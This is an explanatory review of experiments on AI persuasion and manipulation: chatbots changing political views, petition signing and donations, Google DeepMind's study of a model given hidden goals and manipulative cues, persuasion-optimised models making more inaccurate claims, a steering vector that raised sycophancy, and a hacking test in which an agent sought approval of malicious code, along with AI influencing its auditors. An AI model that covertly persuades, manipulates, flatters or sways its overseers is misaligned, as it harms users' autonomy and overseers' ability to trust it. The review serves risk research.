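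Participants join through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first complete a short screening task, which lets the researchers exclude anyone who isn't paying attention. They then read a political statement, for example that nurses should get a larger pay rise, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 on three similar questions. The researchers average the three ratings.

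A computer then randomly assigns each person to a persuasion group, where a chatbot argues for the statement, or to a control group. AISI's second series used an active control group, which chatted about a non-political topic. Conversations last two to ten turns, and each turn is one message from the participant and one reply. Afterwards everyone answers the same three questions again.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings:

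effect = average final rating (persuasion group) − average final rating (control group)

Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasion group ends at 63 and the control group ends at 51. The chatbot's effect is 12 points rather than the full 13, because the control group rose one point just from answering the same questions twice.

Because chance decides who joins which group, the formula works without the first rating. Researchers use that rating to make the estimate more precise, by fitting

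final rating = a + b × first rating + effect × group

where group is 1 for the persuasion group and 0 for the control group. Most of the spread in final ratings comes from opinions people already held, and this step removes it. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, a spread of 25 points shrinks to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error then falls from 2.2 points to 1.3.

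An average effect of 12 points doesn't show how many people moved. Everyone might have moved 12 points, or a quarter might have moved 48 and the rest not at all. The average also depends on where people start, since someone who already rates a statement at 95 can move only five points towards it.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) applied this design to 19 models and 707 political issues relevant to the UK. The total of 76,977 participants combines three experiments, so it may count some people more than once. On average, a persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes and moved people's views by 9.4 points.

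GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The researchers then measured how much other changes added to persuasiveness.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
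| Persuasion training for open models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training for leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The first row reflects model scale. Each tenfold increase in scale adds the same amount, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Those versions differed in their post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in different ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were probably larger than the newer GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive.

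For the persuasion training, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference, but choosing replies with the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A government that tests only frontier models would miss some persuasive systems, including ones without a developer's safeguards.

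Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, education and party. None of these methods added more than one point, and a campaign would have gained more by rewriting one sentence of the model's instructions.

The most persuasive of the eight instructions was to provide facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

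The instruction to use facts may not work for every model, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested it in experiments on American policy issues with 19,145 participants, measuring the share of people who supported a policy rather than movement along a scale. In the first experiment, the instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. It raised the effects of three other models by less than two points each, which could be chance. A tester who used only this instruction would have underestimated GPT-4.1's persuasiveness, so an evaluation needs to try several instructions.

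### The loss of accuracy

In the *Science* study, one model extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and another used web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers also rated a sample, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims did.

Accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Using the reward model lowered that share by less, 2.2 points.

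The researchers then looked at the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These moved views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

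These figures don't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model which has to produce many claims may run out of reliable facts. In one test, the researchers told a model to make information up. The share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The test is weak because this change was so small. The researchers also found that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

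The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable either. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by nearly five percentage points without reducing their persuasiveness. But a developer who trains only for persuasion has no reason to expect the model to stay accurate, and listeners are unlikely to correct the problem. In AISI's second series, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

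### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees rose by 20.3 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot, and by 13.5 points after a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns. To compare the persuasive skill of chatbots and humans, researchers have to let the humans hold conversations too.

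*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders in AISI's second series of studies. Participants chatted by text with a person or one of several models, without being told which. All the persuaders argued for the same ten British policy positions, and the models were instructed to provide information. Three of the four studies measured beliefs, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

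The human persuaders came from four groups:

- Random laypeople were Prolific workers chosen to represent the UK population.
- Selected laypeople were the winners of a tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They included four world champions, and they chose the ten policy positions by vote.
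- Professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with AI. The bonus averaged about £8 or £8.50.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
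|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | Four days' notice and about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Adding a group's effect to AI's lead over that group gives AI's effect. The result is 12.9 for both random laypeople (4.7 + 8.2) and elite debaters (8.3 + 4.6). This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both leads compare people with the same pool of AI conversations. AI moved views 2.7 times as far as laypeople did and about one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Even with their experience, research and practice, the debaters closed less than half the gap between laypeople and AI.

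Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% in the human groups.

Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. Most people held too few conversations for a precise score, so the researchers allowed for luck by adjusting extreme results towards the group's average. The highest adjusted estimate was 9.9 points. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates in the first two studies were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The researchers therefore found no one who was reliably better than AI, though experienced politicians or negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

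### Why AI had the advantage

The researchers first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the participant's views. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on participants rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

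The coached debaters reached 9.7 points, the highest result for any human group, and AI still led them by 4.1. (This lead comes from an analysis of the first two studies alone, which puts AI's effect at 13.9 points instead of 12.9.)

The researchers then restricted the AI. In the first study, AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second, some of the models had to match the debaters' speed and length. The delay was easy to impose, but models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

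target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length in words, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If E is 51 and the model has averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its overall average down to 51.

Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI probably still wrote more words in total, because it kept participants talking for 6.4 turns against the debaters' 4.7, yet it did no better than the debaters. This suggests that AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available, not from any special skill with words.

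The researchers randomly assigned participants to the restricted AI, so the limits must have caused the drop. But they changed speed and length at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't prove that the drop came from the AI presenting fewer facts, though other evidence supports this. The limits cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

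The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between AI and people was no longer significant. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with limits, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random and other qualities of a conversation may increase with it.

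Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The third is closer to manipulation, because people would be swayed by how many arguments there are without assessing them, whereas in the first two they respond to reasons. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

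AISI has published the computed measures and 24 sample transcripts. It withholds the other transcripts from outsiders because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### How long the changes last

In the *Science* study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,782 participants from the three belief studies rate the issues again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, an estimate consistent with zero.

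Little of the change in belief from a single conversation thus remains after ten months. The conversation could still affect a vote held a few days later, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the change last.

### Whether paid participants are like ordinary users

One objection is that the participants were paid to sit through arguments they would otherwise have ignored. The researchers reply that participants in both series could leave after two turns, and in the *Science* study would still have received their fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns. That suggests people found the conversations engaging once they had started, but it doesn't show that they would have started them without payment.

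Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered American voters to use it. After four weeks, they assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had one conversation at the end in which the chatbot openly tried to change their views on basic income.

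Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have shifted about 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Only 60% of the people it was supposed to persuade ever had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But the passing remarks themselves must also have been weak, because even if the whole effect came from that 60%, the effect on them would be only about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6), less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

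Hidden persuasion worked better when people discussed the subject at length. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. A version with hidden instructions to present social media favourably shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

The objection is therefore largely right about how widely the results apply. AISI's experiments measure how persuasive a model is in a long conversation about politics, and such conversations seem to be uncommon in everyday use. The field experiment was not entirely natural either, since participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. The chatbot also had to raise the subject being studied, so the experiment's results apply less to people who ask a chatbot for political advice themselves.

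### Answers that please the researcher

Participants might also change their rating because they can guess what the researchers hope to find. A control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members don't have the persuasive conversation that would let them guess the desired answer.

Some evidence suggests that participants' wish to please the researchers has little effect on the results. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Mummolo and Peterson, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results of experiments with more than 12,000 people. In experiments with chatbots, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they learned that the chatbot intended to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reported a similar benefit from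 a general warning before the conversation. People who wanted to please the researchers should have changed their beliefs more once they knew the aim. But some may have wanted to show that nobody could manipulate them, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also argue that politeness can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained weren't just politeness, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Politeness is less of a problem for their comparison with human persuaders, because participants talking to a debater had the same reason to be polite as those talking to AI.

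Even people who sincerely change their ratings may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

### Weakly held opinions

Another possibility is that chatbots mainly change opinions that people barely held. The researchers favoured such issues to some extent. For the first part of the *Science* study, they picked positions with moderate public support so that views could move in either direction. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it.

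But chatbots also changed views on familiar disputes. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, they moved support by about 20 percentage points on immigration and 14 on the minimum wage, both of which Americans have argued about for decades. In AISI's second series, AI's persuasive lead over people was larger among participants who began with less sympathy for the position (8.7 points) than among those who began with more (3.7), although this may be partly because the second group had less room to move. The lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0).

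A companion study, run before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, looked at the choice between candidates, which is a harder test. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot that argued for the candidate a person liked less moved opinions by roughly ten points. Argyle, a researcher quoted in the article, pointed out that a chatbot can make people feel warmer towards an opposing candidate without changing how they see their own. Such a shift would change few votes among people who have already decided.

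### Text and speech

AISI's results come from typed conversations. This is realistic for some campaigns, which already hold two-way conversations with voters by text message. But if AI's advantage comes from writing quickly, that advantage should shrink in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, far slower than people talk, and a voice assistant can't usefully talk faster than its listener can follow. A human speaker may also gain from rapport, though Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies found only small benefits from video and none from adding attentive, non-judgemental listening.

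*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 616 people spoke aloud with a model about feminism. The model argued for one side, argued for the other or took no side. It flattered or accommodated almost everyone, but this was not associated with how far their opinions changed. That fits AISI's finding that information matters more than warmth. The trial had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI would still persuade better than people in spoken conversation.

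### Participants who use AI themselves

Some people in these experiments may secretly be using AI. If human persuaders did so, the experiments would understate AI's lead over humans. It would be more serious if the people being persuaded let an AI system hold the conversation and fill in the ratings. The experiment would then partly measure how easily one model persuades another, and the Shanghai laboratory's simulated voter was much easier to persuade than real people. If one participant in twenty were an AI system whose ratings moved 50 points, those participants would contribute 2.5 points to the average effect.

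As a precaution, AISI disabled copying and pasting for everyone in its second series and required participants to pass a screening test of their engagement. The debaters' slow typing suggests they mostly wrote their own messages. But someone can retype a chatbot's answer, and an agent that controls a web browser can type without pasting, so these measures probably won't be enough as agents become cheaper.

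The ban on pasting also made the contest less fair to the human persuaders. Campaign workers who text voters can normally send prepared paragraphs, which is the easiest way for a person to match a model's speed. Speed and length explain much of AI's lead, so experts might have narrowed that lead if they could have pasted in their own prepared arguments.

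## Experiments on whether chatbots change what people do

Most trials of AI persuasion have measured only changes in opinion, although campaigners, advertisers and fraudsters usually want people to act. A person can finish a conversation convinced that a charity does good work and still give it nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of studies with more than 80,000 participants, gives examples from outside the laboratory. In one, state-linked groups used AI to build false identities so that Western companies would hire them as IT workers.

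### The petition experiments

AISI's researchers ran two experiments on actions, in September 2025 and March 2026. As *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports, they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the welfare of mother pigs, and went as follows:

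1. A computer assigned each participant a petition at random. The participant rated their support for it and for the organisation behind it.
2. About four in five participants then discussed the petition with a frontier model, which had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest formed an active control group and chatted with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes.
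3. Everyone gave the same ratings again, and the researchers asked whether they wanted to sign.
4. Anyone who agreed went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, accepted updates from the organisation and clicked a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The last step makes this a much better measure than asking people what they intend to do, because participants who only wanted to please the researchers could have said yes and then closed the page.

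In the first experiment, which had 8,000 participants, the conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra signature for every eight conversations. In the second, which had 9,950 participants, it raised signing by 19.7 points, or roughly one extra signature for every five. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, gives the signing rates as about 21% without the conversation and 40% with it. Faisal attributes these rates to all 14,779 people, but they match only the second experiment. With groups of that size, the margin of error is about two points.

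The second experiment used newer models, two different petitions and a new set of persuasion strategies. The new strategies can't explain the whole increase, because one instruction appeared in both experiments and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16.

The conversations had smaller effects on actions the model wasn't mainly asking for. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of 50p to £4 to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had discussed the petition gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 8p. They also clicked slightly more often in a dull task that earned the organisation 3p per click, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

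The researchers compared their results with earlier experiments on petitions and found that many other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, had similar or smaller effects. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiments varied widely. The control group had no conversation about the petition, so the 19.7-point effect includes any effect a competent human would have had in the same seven minutes.

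### Changing minds and prompting action

The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. They checked whether the combinations and strategies that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so they don't show that people sign petitions regardless of what they think. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only eight strategies. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one between about −0.6 and 0.8.

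The results for one particular instruction are stronger evidence. Telling a model to provide facts about the issue had worked best in AISI's earlier experiments on opinions. In the first petition experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, yet it produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, it was again among the best at changing opinions but came last of the eight for signatures:

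| Strategy | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| The model chooses freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person from shared values to a firm pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between the last two rows. They were stirring emotions, telling people they are the kind of person who acts on their values, having them imagine regretting inaction, and showing that individual actions have measurable results. Even the weakest strategy had a large effect, so the researchers suggest that a campaign's main obstacle would be getting people to talk to the chatbot.

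Some of these strategies are harder to classify than an argument based on facts. Helping someone plan is a normal part of good advice. A ladder of commitments relies on people's wish to appear consistent, which comes closer to exploiting a weakness. In every persuasive conversation, the model also had instructions to hide its aim. Fact-checking exposed the inaccurate claims in AISI's experiments on beliefs, but it would not detect a model that used such a ladder without making false claims.

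Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. This makes the result less alarming in one respect, because many of the extra signatures came from people acting on views they already held. But a trial that measures only beliefs can miss an important kind of political influence, since a chatbot could help one side by getting more of its supporters to act, even if it changed nobody's mind.

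### Raising money for charity

The final study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared the model with human fundraisers, which the petition experiments had not done. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and chose Save the Children as the cause because the firm had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. Participants had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the model to explain what individual donations achieve. A control group chatted about an unrelated subject and had the same chance to donate.

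AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p, compared with 6.6 points for the canvassers. The difference was 14.7 points, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

Faisal's summary that AI raised three times as much for charity as canvassers did refers to the increases over the control group, not to total donations. If the control group had given 30p on average, for example, people who talked to AI would have given 51p, about 1.4 times the 37p given by those who talked to canvassers.

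The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers. Among those who gave, the average gift was 12.9 points larger with AI, so most of AI's overall lead in donations seems to have come from larger gifts.

It is less clear why AI persuaded people to donate more. In the experiments on beliefs, AI's lead over debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. They didn't repeat that test with donations. Speed may matter less for donations, given that the fact-heavy instruction was the least effective one for petitions. Participants rated AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion mechanisms in the questionnaire, including how much it had helped them plan and commit to giving, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that such ratings may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

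About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. Such fading greatly limits one conversation's influence on opinions, but it matters less for completed actions. A fraudster who needs only one bank transfer, for example, already has the money by the time the victim is no longer convinced.

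### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The petition and donation experiments tested persuasion for real causes. Akbulut and colleagues made the main attempt to measure harmful manipulation, using Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the US (3,749 participants), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762).

About a third of participants read slanted information cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one of two options and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. The rest talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could take two kinds of action. The sums below are for the US.

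| Domain | Decision | Action without payment | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition | Give part of a $3 bonus to a civic group |
| Finance | Divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest part of a $1 bonus in the chosen funds |
| Health | Choose between a stronger supplement and one with fewer risks | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

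The civic groups, funds and supplements did not exist, as the researchers explained to participants at the end.

The study measured changes of belief in two ways. A belief "flipped" if someone began on the opposite side from the model or cards and ended on their side of the midpoint. It was "strengthened" if someone began neutral or already on that side and moved further. These were the statistically significant differences between the groups:

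| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards, and the manipulative model did best | The model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards |
| Flipped belief | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | The manipulative model beat the other model and the cards |
| Action without payment | Both models beat the cards | None | None |
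| Action with money | None | Both models beat the cards | None |

The models therefore outperformed the cards on only two of the six measures of action, signing a petition and investing a bonus, and both results need careful interpretation.

In the policy task, everyone saw a petition that matched their own final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures that also matched the model's goal. A model could score higher on this measure just by persuading more people to agree with its goal, even if it made nobody more willing to sign. AISI avoided this problem by asking people to sign the petition they were assigned, whether or not they agreed with it.

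The models had their largest effects in finance, where Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. If so, part of the effect came from teaching rather than manipulation.

The weak results in health are also ambiguous. Participants found the models more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of their safety training on medical subjects. But the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so the models may have done badly partly because they were compared with stronger material.

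### More manipulation without more success

In the policy conversations, the share of replies containing manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate. If the cues worked, people who talked to the manipulative model should also have changed more.

The instructions made a significant difference on only two measures, strengthened beliefs in finance and flipped beliefs in health. They made no significant difference to any outcome in public policy, or to any of the six actions across the three domains.

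Among the individual cues, vilifying an opposing group and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change of belief, but appeals to fear and guilt were not. None of the cues was significantly associated with actions.

DeepMind's researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say which tactics led to the manipulative model's two successes in finance and health, or how often it used them. The lack of a consistent link between how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well it influences people therefore doesn't show that manipulation is harmless or never works.

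Testers may find the other model's result more troubling, because it got more people to invest their bonus than the cards did even though it was instructed not to deceive anyone.

### Differences between countries

All twelve outcomes (four in each domain) differed between at least two of the countries. Results from India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the US and the UK were often similar. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs, so opinions again predicted behaviour poorly.

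These comparisons do not show that Indians are easier to manipulate. The researchers combined the experimental groups and looked at how often each outcome occurred. They did not compare how much the model added to the effect of the cards in each country. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition or consult an adviser regardless of what they had just read. The policies also differed between countries, and one of the Indian ones concerned farm subsidies.

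The differences still support the researchers' advice to test a model in the places where people will use it. AISI recruited only UK residents for its petition experiments, so even its precise estimates may not hold in other countries.

### Financial and emotional decisions

DeepMind's study left out companionship, romance and mental health, where a manipulator could exploit much stronger feelings than people have when choosing between two funds. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) covered some of these areas in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to different conditions to test how susceptible they were to manipulation in financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. They concluded that people are susceptible to manipulation by AI.

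The trial had only 233 participants, which limits what it can add to that conclusion. Even with only two equal groups, the margin of error for a difference between percentages near 50% would be about 13 points. A trial this size can detect a large effect, but it can't estimate that effect precisely or reliably show whether people are more vulnerable over money or over a quarrel. Its main value is as a reason to run a larger trial on emotional decisions, which experiments on policy and fundraising can't replace.

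### What small stakes and ethics rules leave untested

In the donation study, participants gave away money from a £1 bonus that the researchers had just given them. People may part with an unexpected £1 more easily than with their own savings. The bonus was also less than 3% of what the average donor gave to Save the Children through AppcoUK, which raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 each.

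The first petition experiment provides a limited check on this, because its bonuses varied. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the conversation raised donations by 12p. If the two groups were equal in size, that is about 4% of their average bonus, close to the 4.9% for all participants. The effect didn't fall sharply with larger bonuses, but £4 is a small amount, and the money came from the researchers.

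The researchers acknowledge that the actions in the petition study required relatively little of participants, and suggest vaccination and dieting as harder tests. Such decisions also take longer. In all these donation and petition experiments, participants acted minutes after the conversation, whereas someone considering a large investment can wait a week, ask a relative or search for complaints about the fund. DeepMind's participants had to stay in their browser window because a search would have revealed that the organisations were fictional. This removed one of the best defences against manipulation, and could make the model look more effective than it would be in ordinary life.

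Other features of the trials could make AI look less effective than it is. The chatbots were unfamiliar to participants and had only a few minutes with them, while someone who uses a model every day may have told it their worries and come to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their comparison between AI and human strangers may not apply to friends or doctors either. A trial lasting months could test the effect of familiarity, but it would raise further ethical problems if the model then tried to exploit that familiarity.

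The rule against doing participants real harm most limits research on the question DeepMind set out to study. In the finance task, the researchers pushed some participants towards the risky fund and others towards the safe one, and neither choice could do real damage. The result shows that a model can steer people, but not how often it could steer them into something they would badly regret. The EU bans certain manipulative AI practices only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". An ethical experiment may not cause that much harm, so evidence about it has to come largely from real cases.

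Paid survey participants also don't represent people making decisions at work. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with harmful goals could influence its auditors. An auditor should be better prepared than a participant choosing a supplement, and may have colleagues who can check the decision, but might deal with the same persuasive system every day. Experiments with £1 donations provide little evidence about whether these safeguards or the repeated exposure would matter more.

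Critics also question whether such effects would reach many people. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026) expects in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that meaningful influence will be harder to achieve than the test results suggest. Their argument is strongest for mass political campaigns, which first have to get millions of uninterested people to start a conversation with a chatbot.

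A low rate of persuasion can be enough when only one person needs to agree, as in AISI's hacking test, where an agent tried to get malicious code approved. If an agent persuades 2% of the people it approaches, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 people agrees is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

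## Experiments on attachment to chatbots and on guessing what people hide

Most of the experiments on beliefs and actions involved a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Some influence may require more than that, because people can become attached to a system they talk to every day, and a system may be able to exploit what it learns about them. AISI has studied both possibilities, mostly in separate experiments.

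The main study of attachment is a month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. It tested the effects of "relationship-seeking" in chatbots. A relationship-seeking chatbot acts human, for example by joking, simulating emotions and claiming lived experience, and tries to build a bond with the user, for example by confiding in them.

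### How the researchers adjusted the trait

To make a chatbot warmer, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations. They used this instead of telling the chatbot to be warm because a user can undo that instruction by asking it to behave more like a tool.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

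new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves normally when the number λ is zero. Positive values make it warmer, and negative values make it colder and more formal.

The researchers found the vector using nearly 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They did not change the model itself, Llama-3.1-70B.

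When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of models that relied on written instructions changed by about four points. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the model seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and remained coherent.

But the vector also raised the model's rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but it still can't fully separate the effects of a friendly manner from those of a tendency to agree.

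### Who talked to which model

The trial consisted of two studies, which is why some accounts give it about 2,000 participants and others about 3,500. In the main study, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 different people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The total is 3,534, which Gausen rounded to 3,500.

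Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five levels of λ, to a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates), and to a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. This made 20 combinations, with about 400 people at each level of λ in the main study.

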